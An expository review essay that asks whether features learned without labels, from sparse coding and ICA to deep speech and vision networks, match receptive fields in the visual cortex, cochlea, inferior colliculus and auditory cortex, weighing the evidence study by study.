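Experiments on learning often cannot show whether brains learn in any comparable way, because the animals work for rewards. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues separated exposure from reward in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (*Nature*, 2025). Mice ran through virtual corridors whose walls showed natural textures, such as leaves or circles. Thirsty mice in the task group could get water in only one of two corridors, and after about two weeks they licked in anticipation mainly in that one. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods without rewards, and a third saw only gratings.

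The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once, in V1 and the visual areas beyond it. They counted a neuron as selective if its average responses to the two corridors differed by at least 0.3 standard deviations. After learning, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the midline of the brain. The same change appeared in the unrewarded mice but not in those that had seen gratings. Only the front visual areas of the task group developed a signal that rose before an expected reward and stopped when the water arrived.

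The comparison of selectivity is based on four task mice and nine unrewarded mice, all adults. It is also more relevant to complex textures than to low-level features. The overall share of selective neurons in V1 barely changed, and the researchers had matched the textures in spatial frequency so that the mice would have to rely on more complex properties. The recordings also don't identify the learning objective, since sparse coding, prediction and several other rules could all produce changes without reward.

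Another experiment tested whether exposure helps with later learning, as it does in artificial networks. Eleven mice spent ten days running through the textured corridors without rewards, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five had no such exposure. All then trained for five days to find water in one of two textured corridors. On the first day they had to lick for the water, only the mice that had seen the textures before training told the corridors apart. By the fifth day, all three groups distinguished them well.

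## Do features learned from images match those of the early visual system?

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the overall selectivity of V1 barely changed when mice ran past textured walls. The evidence that unlabelled images can produce features like those of V1 comes mainly from computer models, whose filters researchers compare with recordings from single cells in monkeys and cats. They first judged the resemblance by eye. Later they compared how often each shape occurs in many filters with how often it occurs in many cells, which is a harder test.

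### The first edge filters

Each simple cell responds to a small area of the image, prefers stripes or edges at one orientation, and responds to a limited range of spatial frequencies. Before 1996, several unsupervised algorithms had produced filters with some of these properties, but none had produced a complete set with all three. Olshausen and Field obtained such a set that year with sparse coding.

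Their result depended partly on how they prepared the photographs. In natural scenes the strength of a component falls roughly in inverse proportion to its spatial frequency, so coarse patterns dominate the squared error, and an algorithm that minimises this error will neglect fine ones. Olshausen and Field therefore multiplied each component by

R(f) = f · exp(−(f/200)⁴)

where f is the frequency in cycles per picture and each picture is 512 pixels wide. The first factor evens out the strengths. A component at 100 cycles per picture, for example, gains about nine times as much as one at 10. The second factor removes the finest detail, where the square pixel grid creates artefacts.

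After training, nearly all the filters covered a small part of the 16 by 16 patch, each with its own slant and scale, while a few coarse ones spread over the whole patch. Together, the filters covered the range of positions, slants and scales. They also suited the images better than random filters did, reconstructing each patch with an error of 10% of the image variance while keeping activity much sparser. Olshausen and Field measured sparseness by kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises when a quantity is usually near zero and occasionally very large. Kurtosis was 20 for the learned filters and 7 for random ones.

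In sparse coding, a learned pattern is one of the parts from which the code rebuilds an image, whereas a receptive field is the pattern that drives a cell. The two can differ because the units compete. To measure the units' receptive fields, Olshausen and Field presented single bright pixels at every position and recorded each unit's response, much as a physiologist maps a cell with spots of light. The maps closely resembled the learned patterns. On average, the filters responded to a range of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Simple cells respond to a range of about 1.5 octaves, and their receptive fields are about twice as long as they are wide. Olshausen and Field considered these figures reasonably similar.

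Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained similar filters with ICA. Their network passes each filter's output through an S-shaped function and adjusts the weights so that the outputs together carry as much information as possible. For images, this also makes the outputs nearly independent. They trained the network on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. It learned 144 filters, as many as there are pixels in a patch.

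Bell and Sejnowski first removed the correlations between pixels with a symmetric "whitening" step, in which each output is roughly one pixel's brightness minus that of its surroundings. They compare this step to processing in the retina and the relay station between the eye and the cortex, where most cells have round receptive fields with opposing centres and surrounds. The learned step would then correspond to V1. Training from random weights, or on patches without whitening, gave similar filters but took much longer.

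Most of the 144 filters were small and oriented. One responded to the overall brightness of the patch, and some were fine checkerboards. The kurtosis of their outputs averaged 10.0, compared with 4.5 for whitening alone and 3.7 for PCA. Unlike simple cells, the filters did not cover a wide range of scales. Most were thin edge detectors near the limit of the pixel grid. Bell and Sejnowski explain that small filters are numerous because it takes more of them to cover a patch. When they ran the same algorithm on Olshausen and Field's preprocessed photographs, the parts from which the code rebuilds images became small Gabor-like patterns at several scales, so the range of scales depended on how the photographs were prepared.

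### Comparing whole populations

A few selected filters can resemble a few selected cells even if the two populations differ, so in 1998 van Hateren and van der Schaaf, in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, compared the distributions of several properties across filters and cells, one property at a time. They took 4,212 photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns with a calibrated digital camera, corrected for lens blur, and used the logarithm of brightness, which roughly imitates the first stages of vision. Each run of ICA used 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels from about a hundred consecutive photographs, and they combined the results of 33 to 160 runs. The cell recordings came from earlier studies of simple cells in macaque V1, mostly cells that serve the centre of gaze.

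| Property | p-value for the difference between filters and cells |
|---|---|
| Range of spatial frequencies | above 0.26 |
| Range of slants | above 0.18 |
| Length | above 0.68 |
| Ratio of length to width | above 0.47 |
| Preferred spatial frequency | below 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if filters and cells had the same distribution. For the first four properties, the p-values give no reason to think that the distributions differ, but this does not show that they are the same. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the variation between image sets as a wide margin of error. One set of photographs, mostly of grass and reeds by the water, gave noticeably different filters from a set taken inside a wood. They also stretched the learned distribution of lengths to fit the cells, because the camera's pixels do not correspond to a known visual angle in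 the monkey, so the test could compare only the shape of that distribution. The most common range of slants was 20 to 30 degrees for the filters and 30 to 40 for the cells, a difference within the margin.

The filters clearly differ from simple cells in preferred spatial frequency. Simple cells range from coarse to fine, whereas the filters cluster near the finest scale the pixel grid allows, as Bell and Sejnowski's did. The grid also affected the filters' orientation. Too many were horizontal or vertical, and some of this excess remained when van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle, which removes any preferred orientation from the images themselves.

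They suspected that the mismatch in spatial frequency came partly from using still photographs. In a preliminary analysis of video, coarse filters were abundant and were associated with fast movement in the scene. The match improved when van Hateren and Dan Ruderman trained filters on video. A system trained only on still images may therefore lack coarse filters because they are most useful for things that move.

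### Blob-like cells and a stricter form of sparseness

Learned features and real receptive fields can have similar histograms of single properties even when their two-dimensional shapes differ. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, mapped whole receptive fields in anaesthetised macaques by reverse correlation, using a rapid sequence of random gratings. The eyes had to stay still because, for a cell that prefers 4 cycles per degree, an eye movement of a thirtieth of a degree shifts the pattern by 48 degrees of phase, enough to blur the map. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements for this reason, which left 70 cells.

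A Gabor function fitted most of the cells well. To compare their shapes regardless of position, slant and size, Ringach measured the envelope in units of the stripes:

n_x = σ_x · f  and  n_y = σ_y · f

Here f is the spatial frequency of the stripes, σ_x is the width of the envelope across them and σ_y is its length along them. The number n_x determines how many stripes are visible. In a field with a bright central bar, the dark stripe on either side is about 61% as strong as the bar if n_x is 0.5, but only about 4% as strong if n_x is 0.2. If n_x and n_y are both small, the field is a round blob.

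The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve from blobs to elongated fields with several stripes. Ringach then plotted ICA filters from van Hateren, and filters from a later version of sparse coding, on the same axes. The ICA filters almost all fell in one place, so they had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in position, orientation and size. The sparse-coding filters were more varied. The filters in both sets had too many stripes, and at most a few in each set were blobs, although cells with blob-shaped fields are common in all layers of macaque V1.

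By the same arithmetic, the average frequency range of 1.1 octaves in Olshausen and Field's filters corresponds to an n_x of about 0.5, and the 1.5 octaves of a typical simple cell to about 0.4. The 1996 filters therefore already had more stripes than typical simple cells. Van Hateren's ICA filters had matched macaque cells in four of five comparisons, so the answer depends heavily on which measurements researchers use.

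The cells and the learned filters were partly similar in symmetry. The cells fell into two groups, one with a bar at the centre and one with a border between light and dark. Cells sharply tuned for orientation and spatial frequency tended to belong to the second group, as did the filters from sparse coding. Earlier studies of cats had found no such grouping. Ringach did not conclude that efficient coding is wrong, because the learned shapes also depend on the choice of images, the preprocessing, the algorithm and whether the images move. Ringach also doubted that squared error is the right measure of how well a code represents an image, since it poorly predicts how similar two images look to people.

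Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, attributed the mismatch to the form of the penalty. The usual sparse coding penalties grow with the size of each activity, which allows many units to be weakly active. Rehn and Sommer instead used a fixed penalty for each active unit, however strong its activity.

Suppose only one unit is available, and its filter has length 1. If the filter matches the input with a strength of 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 times the absolute activity makes the unit's best activity 0.15. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 for any nonzero activity, the unit stays inactive, because using it would reduce the squared error by only 0.04. If the match strength is 1, the best activity is 0.95 under the proportional penalty and 1 under the fixed penalty. The fixed penalty therefore eliminates weak activity and leaves strong activity unchanged.

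An ordinary penalty changes smoothly with activity, so a program can improve the code in small steps. A fixed penalty for each active unit is harder to optimize because the program has to choose which units to switch on, and there are far too many combinations to search. Rehn and Sommer used a network in which units switch each other off when their filters overlap, which finds a good combination but not necessarily the best. They trained it on whitened natural images, with three times as many units as inputs. Its filters ranged from blobs to elongated edge detectors, and the distribution of their shapes closely matched the distributions in cat and monkey V1.

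This shows that a sparse code can produce the diversity of real cells, but Rehn and Sommer set out to explain Ringach's data, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. A strict penalty may also be unnecessary, since other simulations produced a variety of shapes that looked similar using the ordinary absolute-value penalty and four times as many units as pixels. V1 has far more units per input than either model, about 500 for every input fibre by the estimate that Rehn and Sommer cite.

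These models' learning rules are also hard to implement with real neurons. In *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, Dodds and DeWeese (2019) knew of only one algorithm, SAILnet, that learned the varied receptive field shapes of V1 with units that fire in discrete spikes and connections that change using only local signals. The evidence is therefore mostly about which code would suit natural images, with much less about how a brain would learn it.

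### What links animal cells to human channels

All these recordings come from animals. The distributions that van Hateren and van der Schaaf used were from macaques, and Ringach compared new macaque recordings with older ones from cats. Cells in the two species had similar ranges of shapes, although the cat cells seemed to have slightly fewer stripes. Ringach suggests that the method could explain this difference, since the cat researchers used small spots of light, which may be too weak to reveal the outer stripes.

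Physiologists rarely record from single cells in human V1, so the link to human perception is indirect. In the 1970s Russell De Valois and colleagues trained macaques and people to detect gratings and found that their contrast sensitivity functions were very similar. Human channels are also tuned much like macaque cells. Colin Blakemore and Fergus Campbell reported in 1969 that the effect of adapting to a grating spans just over one octave of spatial frequency, which is close to the range of a typical simple cell.

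These adaptation experiments identify channels by their selectivity. They provide little evidence about blob-like cells, which respond to nearly every slant and to all coarse patterns. Human channels thus support the comparison with learned edge filters but provide no similar support for the blobs that Rehn and Sommer's model added. The experiments also do not show whether a channel's filter has a bar or a border at its centre, the property that divided Ringach's cells into two groups.

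### Colour

The models described so far learned from greyscale images. When researchers apply ICA to colour photographs, most filters still respond to light and dark, and others contrast red with green or blue with yellow. Patrik Hoyer and Aapo Hyvärinen reported such filters in 2000, and Thomas Wachtler, Te-Won Lee and Terrence Sejnowski found them in 2001 using images converted to cone responses. Colour opponency can emerge without labels, from the way colours vary together in natural scenes.

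A later study measured the colour tuning of such filters with coloured gratings, as physiologists had done for cells in monkeys. The tuning closely resembled that of V1 simple cells, but not that of the unoriented colour cells clustered in small patches of V1. Further work suggests that the retina accounts for part of the remaining difference. Filters learned directly from cone signals tend to lie along two main colour axes. When researchers passed the images through a simulated retina before learning, with separate pathways for increases and decreases in light, the filters preferred a more continuous range of hues, as cells in the early visual cortex do.

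### The first layers of deep networks

Edge and colour filters also appear in networks trained on labelled images. The best-known example is AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained in 2012 to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. Many resemble Gabor functions with different orientations and spatial frequencies, and others are coloured blobs. The network was split across two graphics processors with few connections between them. In every training run, the filters on one processor became mostly black and white and those on the other mostly coloured, although nothing in the training required this division.

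Researchers usually judge the resemblance by looking at pictures of the filters, without making the measurements that Ringach made. The resemblance is also harder to assess in many later networks. Some use first-layer filters of only 3 by 3 pixels, which can represent an edge between light and dark but not several stripes at different slants. Larger Gabor-like patterns can only arise from several layers combined, so researchers must estimate them from the responses of deeper units. Vision transformers, including DINOv2, cut the image into non-overlapping square patches and apply the same weights to each. Their first-layer filters therefore sample the image in large steps, whereas the receptive fields of neighbouring cells in V1 overlap heavily.

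### Learning on top of fixed edges

Passi and colleagues tested whether one simple unsupervised rule could also build the later stages of vision. Each layer of their network applies nine fixed wavelets, which are small filters similar to Gabor functions. Eight of them detect edges, each at a different angle, and the ninth blurs the image. The network keeps only the strength of each edge response and discards its phase, so a border that is light on the left gives the same output as one that is light on the right. PCA then combines these outputs, and the next layer applies the same nine wavelets to the combinations. Every second layer also halves the resolution, so deeper units respond to larger areas of the image.

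The program trains the layers one at a time, without sending error signals back from later layers. It averages each output over the whole image and calculates how these averages vary together.

The test of the final layer, in which people matched groups of images that a unit responded to most or least, used the 50 units whose activity varied most. For each unit, the researchers drew groups of 24 from the 48 images out of a million that gave the highest activity and the 48 that gave the lowest. Guessing gives 50%. Different people took the test for each network, over 100 trials each:

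| Network | Participants | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35 | 68% |
| PCA in the last layer only | 33 | 60% |
| PCA in every layer, 10,000 images | 35 | 87% |
| Trained with a million labelled images | 38 | 96% |

The 60% result shows that PCA cannot extract recognisable features from a stack of untrained layers, so the earlier layers have to learn too. People also responded faster to units with more variable activity, although the correlation was modest (0.37).

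The network's activity also helped predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. In the higher visual areas, unsupervised training gave much better predictions than no training. After further training with labels on only 1,000 images, starting from the PCA weights gave better predictions than starting from random ones, but not with 10,000 images.

These results provide little evidence about how edge detectors arise, because all four networks in the table contained the same fixed wavelets, including the untrained one and the one trained with labels. In the first layer, nine wavelets applied to the red, green and blue values gave 27 outputs. PCA produced 27 combinations of them, so it did not compress the signal at that stage. Passi and colleagues chose fixed wavelets to give the network a known and efficient set of spatial filters. Testing whether their rule discovers edges would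 require starting with random spatial filters and letting PCA change those as well.

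## Do features learned from sound match those of the ear and the auditory brain?

Passi and colleagues' network started with fixed edge detectors, but several programs that learn from sound have started with random filters and ended with filters like those of the cochlea. The comparison is also easier to make than in vision, because reverse correlation gives an auditory nerve fibre's response to a click as a waveform, which a researcher can plot on the same axes as a learned filter.

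### Which sounds produce cochlear filters

In 2002 Michael Lewicki applied ICA to short segments of recorded natural sounds. Animal calls produced filters like those of Fourier analysis, which last for the whole segment and have the same bandwidth in hertz at every frequency. Sounds from non-living sources produced filters like wavelets, which are shorter at higher frequencies and have bandwidths proportional to their centre frequency. Neither kind of sound alone gave bandwidths that change with frequency as they do in the cat's auditory nerve, but training on both together did.

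Animal calls often contain steady harmonics, and one long filter can represent a steady tone with a single large output. A twig snaps within a few milliseconds, so representing the sound efficiently takes short filters that mark when it happens. DeWeese and Zador (2006), in *Efficiency measures*, compare choosing filters to choosing just four words for naming musical instruments. A word for the guitar would be useful for describing a rock band, but a word for all the strings would be better for an orchestra.

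Lewicki made the comparison with the cat using a measure of sharpness called Q10, which is a filter's centre frequency divided by its bandwidth at 10 dB down, where it passes a tenth as much power as at the peak. If every filter is 200 Hz wide, as in Fourier analysis, Q10 rises from 5 at 1,000 Hz to 20 at 4,000 Hz. If every filter's width is a fifth of its centre frequency, as with wavelets, Q10 is 5 everywhere. In the cat's auditory nerve, Q10 rises with frequency, but more slowly than in Fourier analysis.

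Nobody knows the exact mixture of sounds to which the cat's ear has adapted, so a researcher can improve the fit by trying different mixtures and choosing among them. Training on speech alone leaves less room for choice, and Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012) point out in *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* that it fitted the nerve data as well as the best mixture of other sounds.

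### A code made of spikes

ICA cuts a recording into blocks at arbitrary points. A click can fall early in one block and late in another, and ICA needs a separate copy of the same filter for each position. Short, high-frequency filters need the most copies, which biases the learned set towards high frequencies. In 2004 Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, removed the blocks. They described a sound x(t) as a sum of short waveforms, called kernels, which can start at any moment:

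x(t) = Σₘ Σᵢ sᵢᵐ φₘ(t − τᵢᵐ) + ε(t)

Here φₘ is the m-th kernel, τᵢᵐ is the time of its i-th occurrence, sᵢᵐ is the strength of that occurrence, and ε is the remaining error. Smith and Lewicki interpret the strength of each occurrence, or "spike", as the combined firing of a small group of nerve fibres, because a single nerve impulse cannot vary in size.

A method called matching pursuit finds the spikes one at a time. The program compares every kernel with the sound at every position, picks the best match, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what remains. Suppose the sound is the six samples 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.05 and the only kernel is (0.8, 0.6). The best match is at the second sample, with a strength of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 times the kernel leaves only the 0.05, whose best match has a strength of 0.04. This is below the threshold of 0.1 that Smith and Lewicki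 set at the start of training, so the search ends with one spike. If the sound came one sample later, the program would find the same spike one sample later.

The program then improves the kernels by the rule

Δφₘ ∝ Σᵢ sᵢᵐ · (error around τᵢᵐ)

This is the update from Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, applied only at the moments when the kernel occurs. The program also pads each kernel with zeros, lengthens it if learning puts energy into the padding, and trims it if the end stays nearly silent.

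Smith and Lewicki started with 30 kernels of random noise, each 100 samples long, and trained them on recordings of English sentences. Every kernel became a brief tone that starts abruptly and fades gradually, like a gammatone. They compared the kernels with click responses that other researchers had measured in the cat's auditory nerve. Twenty-five kernels had a correlation above 0.8 with a measured response, and the other five had one above 0.5.

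These correlations are less impressive than they look, because Smith and Lewicki picked the measured response with the most similar centre frequency and envelope for each kernel, then aligned the phases by hand. Two tones of the same frequency that start together correlate strongly even if they fade at quite different rates. If their amplitudes decay exponentially at rates a and b, the correlation is about 2√(ab)/(a + b). When one tone fades four times as fast as the other, its bandwidth is four times as large, but the correlation is still 0.8.

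The relation between centre frequency and bandwidth across all the kernels is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on hand-picking a matching fibre for each kernel. Smith and Lewicki plotted the 30 kernels with a large set of nerve fibres and found that bandwidth rose with frequency at the same rate in both, with a similar spread. They judged this from the plot and reported no statistical test.

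They also measured how efficiently the kernels encode speech. They rounded the times and strengths of the spikes to different precisions, calculated the bits per second, and compared the reconstructed speech with the original. At 10,000 to 20,000 bits per second, the fidelity was about twice that of Fourier or wavelet codes. The learned kernels were only slightly more efficient than ordinary gammatones, so a filter shape that physiologists chose to fit animal recordings is nearly as efficient for speech as the best this method found. Above 60,000 bits per second, the Fourier and wavelet codes did better, so the case for cochlear filters as an efficient code applies to codes that tolerate some error.

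A second paper by Smith and Lewicki, in *Nature* in 2006, applied the method to three classes of natural sound, which Zhang (2018) lists in *Efficient auditory coding*: mammal calls, brief environmental sounds such as cracking twigs, and continuous ones such as rain. Training on a mixture of the three gave filters like the cat's, but training on calls alone or environmental sounds alone did not. Training on speech alone again gave filters like the cat's. Cats' ears did not evolve to hear speech, so Smith and Lewicki suggested that speech has adapted to the ear of mammals in general. We would also expect this match if speech merely happens to combine steady tones, in its vowels, with brief noises, in its consonants, and we can't tell from the filters which explanation is right.

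### Other languages and the human ear

All the speech in these studies was American English. Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system*, repeated Lewicki's ICA analysis on fifteen other languages, including Mandarin, Tahitian, Xhosa and Wari', an Amazonian language. They collected about ten minutes of speech in each (seven in Tahitian), cut it into 8-millisecond segments, and plotted Q10 against centre frequency for the learned filters. Q10 rose with frequency in every language, and the slope was close to the cat's in nearly all of them, though clearly steeper in Swedish.

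Stilp and Assgari compared the slopes by eye. For five languages, they had recordings of only one speaker, and ICA trained on one voice tends to learn its harmonics. Stilp and Assgari attribute the scattered results for Tagalog, Urhobo and Vietnamese to having too few speakers, though Urhobo had five, as many as Norwegian. The method also cannot test the lowest cochlear filters, because a filter that lasts 8 milliseconds is at least about 100 Hz wide, roughly three times the width of the human cochlear filter centred on 100 Hz.

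In several languages, mostly those with more speakers, the learned filters were slightly sharper than the cat's, which may bring them closer to human ones. Christopher Shera, John Guinan and Andrew Oxenham concluded in 2002 that human cochlear filters are considerably sharper than those of cats and guinea pigs. They estimated sharpness from the delay of otoacoustic emissions, faint sounds that the ear gives off in response to a tone, because sharper filters respond more slowly. A masking experiment with human listeners agreed with their estimates.

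Mario Ruggero and Andrei Temchin disputed this in 2005, arguing that the sharpness of human tuning is unexceptional, and Enrique Lopez-Poveda and Almudena Eustaquio-Martín criticised the evidence in 2013. But Philip Joris and colleagues recorded from auditory nerve fibres in macaques in 2011 and found sharper tuning than in other laboratory animals, similar to the estimate for people.

If human filters are much sharper than the cat's, the sharper filters from Mandarin and Xhosa fit human hearing better than Smith and Lewicki's kernels, which closely match the cat's. Stilp and Assgari treat their result as support for efficient coding, as Smith and Lewicki did with theirs. Because both results have been counted as support, the theory has not passed a strict test of sharpness. The evidence is firmer that bandwidth grows with centre frequency, since this holds in cats and people whatever the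 exact widths.

The cochlea also responds nonlinearly, and Smith and Lewicki's comparison covers only the linear part of the response. For example, a second tone can suppress a nerve fibre's response to the first, and the fibre's tuning changes with loudness. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) reproduced several such effects by dividing each filter's output by a weighted sum of its neighbours' outputs, with weights derived from the statistics of natural sounds.

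### The midbrain

Most auditory signals travelling from the ear to the cortex pass through a midbrain structure called the inferior colliculus. Researchers compare the spectro-temporal receptive fields of its neurons with features learned from spectrograms, which show the power at each frequency at each moment. A cochleogram is similar to a spectrogram but is made with filters like those of the cochlea.

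Carlson and colleagues applied sparse coding to recorded speech. They cut spectrograms into 216-millisecond segments of 6,400 values and used PCA to reduce each segment to 200 numbers. They then trained networks of 100 to 800 units, in most cases with a fixed penalty for each active unit, like the one Rehn and Sommer used for images.

With 100 units, the network learned several types of feature. Some were harmonic stacks, which are evenly spaced horizontal bands like the harmonics of a voice. Others responded to the onset of sound or to moving formants. The units the network used most had small checkerboards, in which patches that raise the response alternate with patches that lower it. Larger networks learned more complex patterns. Several features, including the checkerboards, resemble receptive fields from the inferior colliculus that no earlier model had predicted. Like real neurons there,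 units with fine resolution in frequency had coarse resolution in time.

Much of this comparison consists of matching selected units to selected neurons by eye. There are also two mismatches. Harmonic stacks are common in the model but apparently rare in the colliculus, although neurons in the dorsal cochlear nucleus, an earlier auditory station, do have such fields. And when Carlson and colleagues trained the network on cochleograms, which should be closer to what the brain receives, it learned smoother and simpler features than from spectrograms.

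Zhang, Hu and colleagues obtained checkerboards from cochleograms in *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* (2019). Their network alternates six layers of sparse coding with six layers of pooling, which keep only the strongest response in a small neighbourhood. The first layer covers 10 milliseconds of sound and the last covers 194. Features in the second sparse coding layer most resembled receptive fields in the inferior colliculus. The distributions of centre frequency, bandwidth, duration and preferred rate of change over time had similar shapes in these features and in cat neurons. However, Zhang and colleagues divided every value by the largest one in its set, which removes any difference in absolute frequency or duration. They also chose the second layer because it matched best.

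The result also depends on how the network learns. Dodds and DeWeese trained SAILnet, the network with spiking units and local learning rules, on both images and speech, and compared it with ordinary sparse coding. On images, SAILnet learned a good counterpart to every type of feature that ordinary sparse coding found, but on speech it did not learn checkerboards. The claimed match with the midbrain depends partly on checkerboards, so it is unclear whether a brain limited to such learning rules could acquire them this way.

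Dodds and DeWeese traced part of the difference to the statistics of speech. The features of images all had similar, symmetrical distributions of activity, while the distributions for speech features varied widely and were often lopsided. For example, speech often contains power at regularly spaced frequencies but almost never contains noise with regularly spaced gaps. It also tends to start abruptly and die away gradually. A learning rule that works for images may therefore fail for sound.

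### The auditory cortex

The evidence for auditory cortex is weaker than that for V1, where Rehn and Sommer's model reproduced the range of receptive-field shapes found in real neurons. Carlson and colleagues describe an earlier study that applied sparse coding to cochleograms of speech. The learned features were roughly consistent with some properties of neurons in primary auditory cortex but did not capture most of the specific shapes that physiologists had reported. The comparison is difficult partly because a cortical neuron often responds to several patterns, which a single spectro-temporal map describes poorly.

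Zhang and colleagues compared the upper layers of their network with recordings from the surface of the human cortex, where single electrodes respond mainly to one class of speech sound. Units in the top layer fell into six groups, each preferring one class, such as nasal consonants (*m* and *n*) or plosives (*p* and *t*). A linear calculation also recovered pitch, the first two formants and voice onset time much more accurately from the top layer than from the cochleogram. This accuracy does not show that the units have the same receptive fields as cortical neurons. Zhang and colleagues did not compare receptive fields in these layers, where a linear map no longer describes the units well.

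In *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics*, Młynarski and McDermott (2017) used a two-layer model to predict what cortical neurons might do. The first layer learned spectro-temporal patterns from speech and environmental sounds. The second learned which of these patterns become active together and how strongly, ignoring their exact values. Some second-layer units grouped patterns that occur together in nature. Others were excited by one set of patterns and inhibited by another that rarely occurs with it. They proposed this kind of opponency as a hypothesis to test, since physiologists had not yet described it in the auditory system.

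A direct comparison with cortical neurons gave a largely negative result. Lu, Ang and colleagues (2023), in *Composite receptive fields in the mouse auditory cortex*, recorded from anaesthetised mice while playing ultrasonic mouse calls and starling songs raised in pitch to suit a mouse's hearing. For each neuron, they estimated several sound patterns that excited or inhibited it. They then trained sparse filtering, an unsupervised algorithm that favours sparse activity, on the same sounds. When they mapped all the patterns so that similar ones lay close together, those from the neurons formed one cluster and those from the algorithm mostly formed another.

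The neural patterns for mouse calls and starling songs clustered together, so the choice of sound made less difference than whether the patterns were neural or learned. Some of the separation between neural and learned patterns could come from noise in the neural estimates. Lu and colleagues tested only one algorithm, and another might match the neural patterns better. Their result still counts against the idea that sparse coding of natural sounds automatically yields cortical receptive fields.

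### The first layers of speech networks

In an early example of deep learning on sound, Lee, Largman and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled spectrograms of speech (*Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks*, 2009). Many of its features looked like individual speech sounds, such as broad patches of high-frequency energy for *s*. But a classifier trained on these features identified phones correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for one trained on MFCCs, which are hand-designed features.

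Later networks could learn from the raw waveform, so their first layers can be compared with cochlear filters. In *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition*, Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues (2018) used transcribed speech to train a whole recogniser, including its front end, the first stage, which turns the waveform into a sequence of features. The front end had 40 or 80 filters, each 25 milliseconds long, which started as random numbers. After training, the filters' centre frequencies were closely spaced at low frequencies and widely spaced at high ones. This arrangement was nearly the same for two collections of speech and for both numbers of filters. Most filters responded to a limited range around their centre frequency.

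The learned arrangement resembled the mel scale but put more filters at low frequencies. Zeghidour and colleagues concluded that the mel scale is not the best one for speech recognition. The difference does not necessarily make the network less like human hearing, because cochlear filters are also more concentrated at low frequencies than filters spaced on the mel scale. Of filters spaced evenly on the mel scale from 0 to 8,000 Hz, 35% lie below 1,000 Hz, compared with 47% of filters spaced by the ERB formula, which estimates the spacing of cochlear filters.

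Zeghidour and colleagues fixed part of their front end in advance. After the learned filters, it squares the output, smooths it over 25 milliseconds and takes the logarithm, as in the calculation of a mel spectrogram. The filters were therefore learned within a system that already measured the energy in each band.

Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, compared two front ends in the same recogniser. One has 150 first-layer filters, each 10 milliseconds long. When trained with transcripts, it learned an arrangement similar to a set of gammatones, with filters that cover wider bands at higher frequencies. The learned filters let through more sound from outside their bands than gammatones do, and some had no clear preferred frequency.

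Vieting and colleagues set some filters to zero to find out which ones the recogniser depended on. Removing the 20 least selective filters changed the word error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, and performance fell clearly only after they had removed 50. Removing just the five most selective filters made performance noticeably worse. This test shows that the recogniser relies on its gammatone-like filters, which a comparison of filter shapes alone cannot show. It does not show that people would make similar errors if they lost the corresponding frequencies.

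The other front end, wav2vec 2.0's, had broader first-layer filters, spread roughly evenly over the frequency range. About 14% responded most at 0 Hz and 10% at 8,000 Hz, the two ends of the range, and some responded to several separate bands. The first layer looked much the same whether Vieting and colleagues trained it with transcripts or used one already trained without labels, so training without labels does not explain why the filters differ from gammatones.

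A likelier explanation is that the filters in the first layer of wav2vec 2.0 are too short. The designers fixed their length at ten samples, or about 0.6 milliseconds, which is less than a full cycle of any tone below 1,600 Hz. A filter that short also responds to a range of frequencies more than 1,000 Hz wide, broader than any cochlear filter centred below 8,000 Hz. The layer therefore could not have learned cochlear filters, whatever data it was trained on.

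| Front end | Length of first-layer filters | Training | Spacing of learned filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeghidour and colleagues | 25 ms | With transcripts | Fine at low frequencies, more so than the mel scale |
| First front end in Vieting and colleagues | 10 ms | With transcripts | Similar to gammatones |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.6 ms | With or without transcripts | Roughly even |

The full front end of wav2vec 2.0 covers 25 milliseconds, so its later layers could still build narrower filters. Choi and Yeo (2022), in *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*, tested this by feeding the front end pure tones from 10 Hz to 8,000 Hz in steps of 10 Hz and measuring how much the output changed at each step. The change was about the same at every step. Going from 100 to 200 Hz therefore changed the output about as much as going from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz, although the first difference is more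 than five times as large on the mel scale.

Vieting and colleagues tested a complete front end with tones and found less even spacing than Choi and Yeo had. The results may not contradict each other, because the tests measure different things and Choi and Yeo used networks trained without labels. Neither result shows the close match to human hearing found with the longer learned filters.

Human-like filter spacing also made little difference to the recogniser's accuracy. On the harder recordings in the standard test, Vieting and colleagues report word error rates of 7.6% for the gammatone-like front end, 7.5% for that of wav2vec 2.0 and 7.2% for an ordinary mel spectrogram. Zeghidour and colleagues had found a larger benefit from learning. Replacing mel features with 80 learned filters cut their error rate from 11.9% to 10.5% on the harder recordings, but only from 3.5% to 3.3% on clean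 speech. A network can apparently transcribe speech well with filters quite unlike those of the cochlea, so good transcription isn't evidence that its low-level features are human-like.

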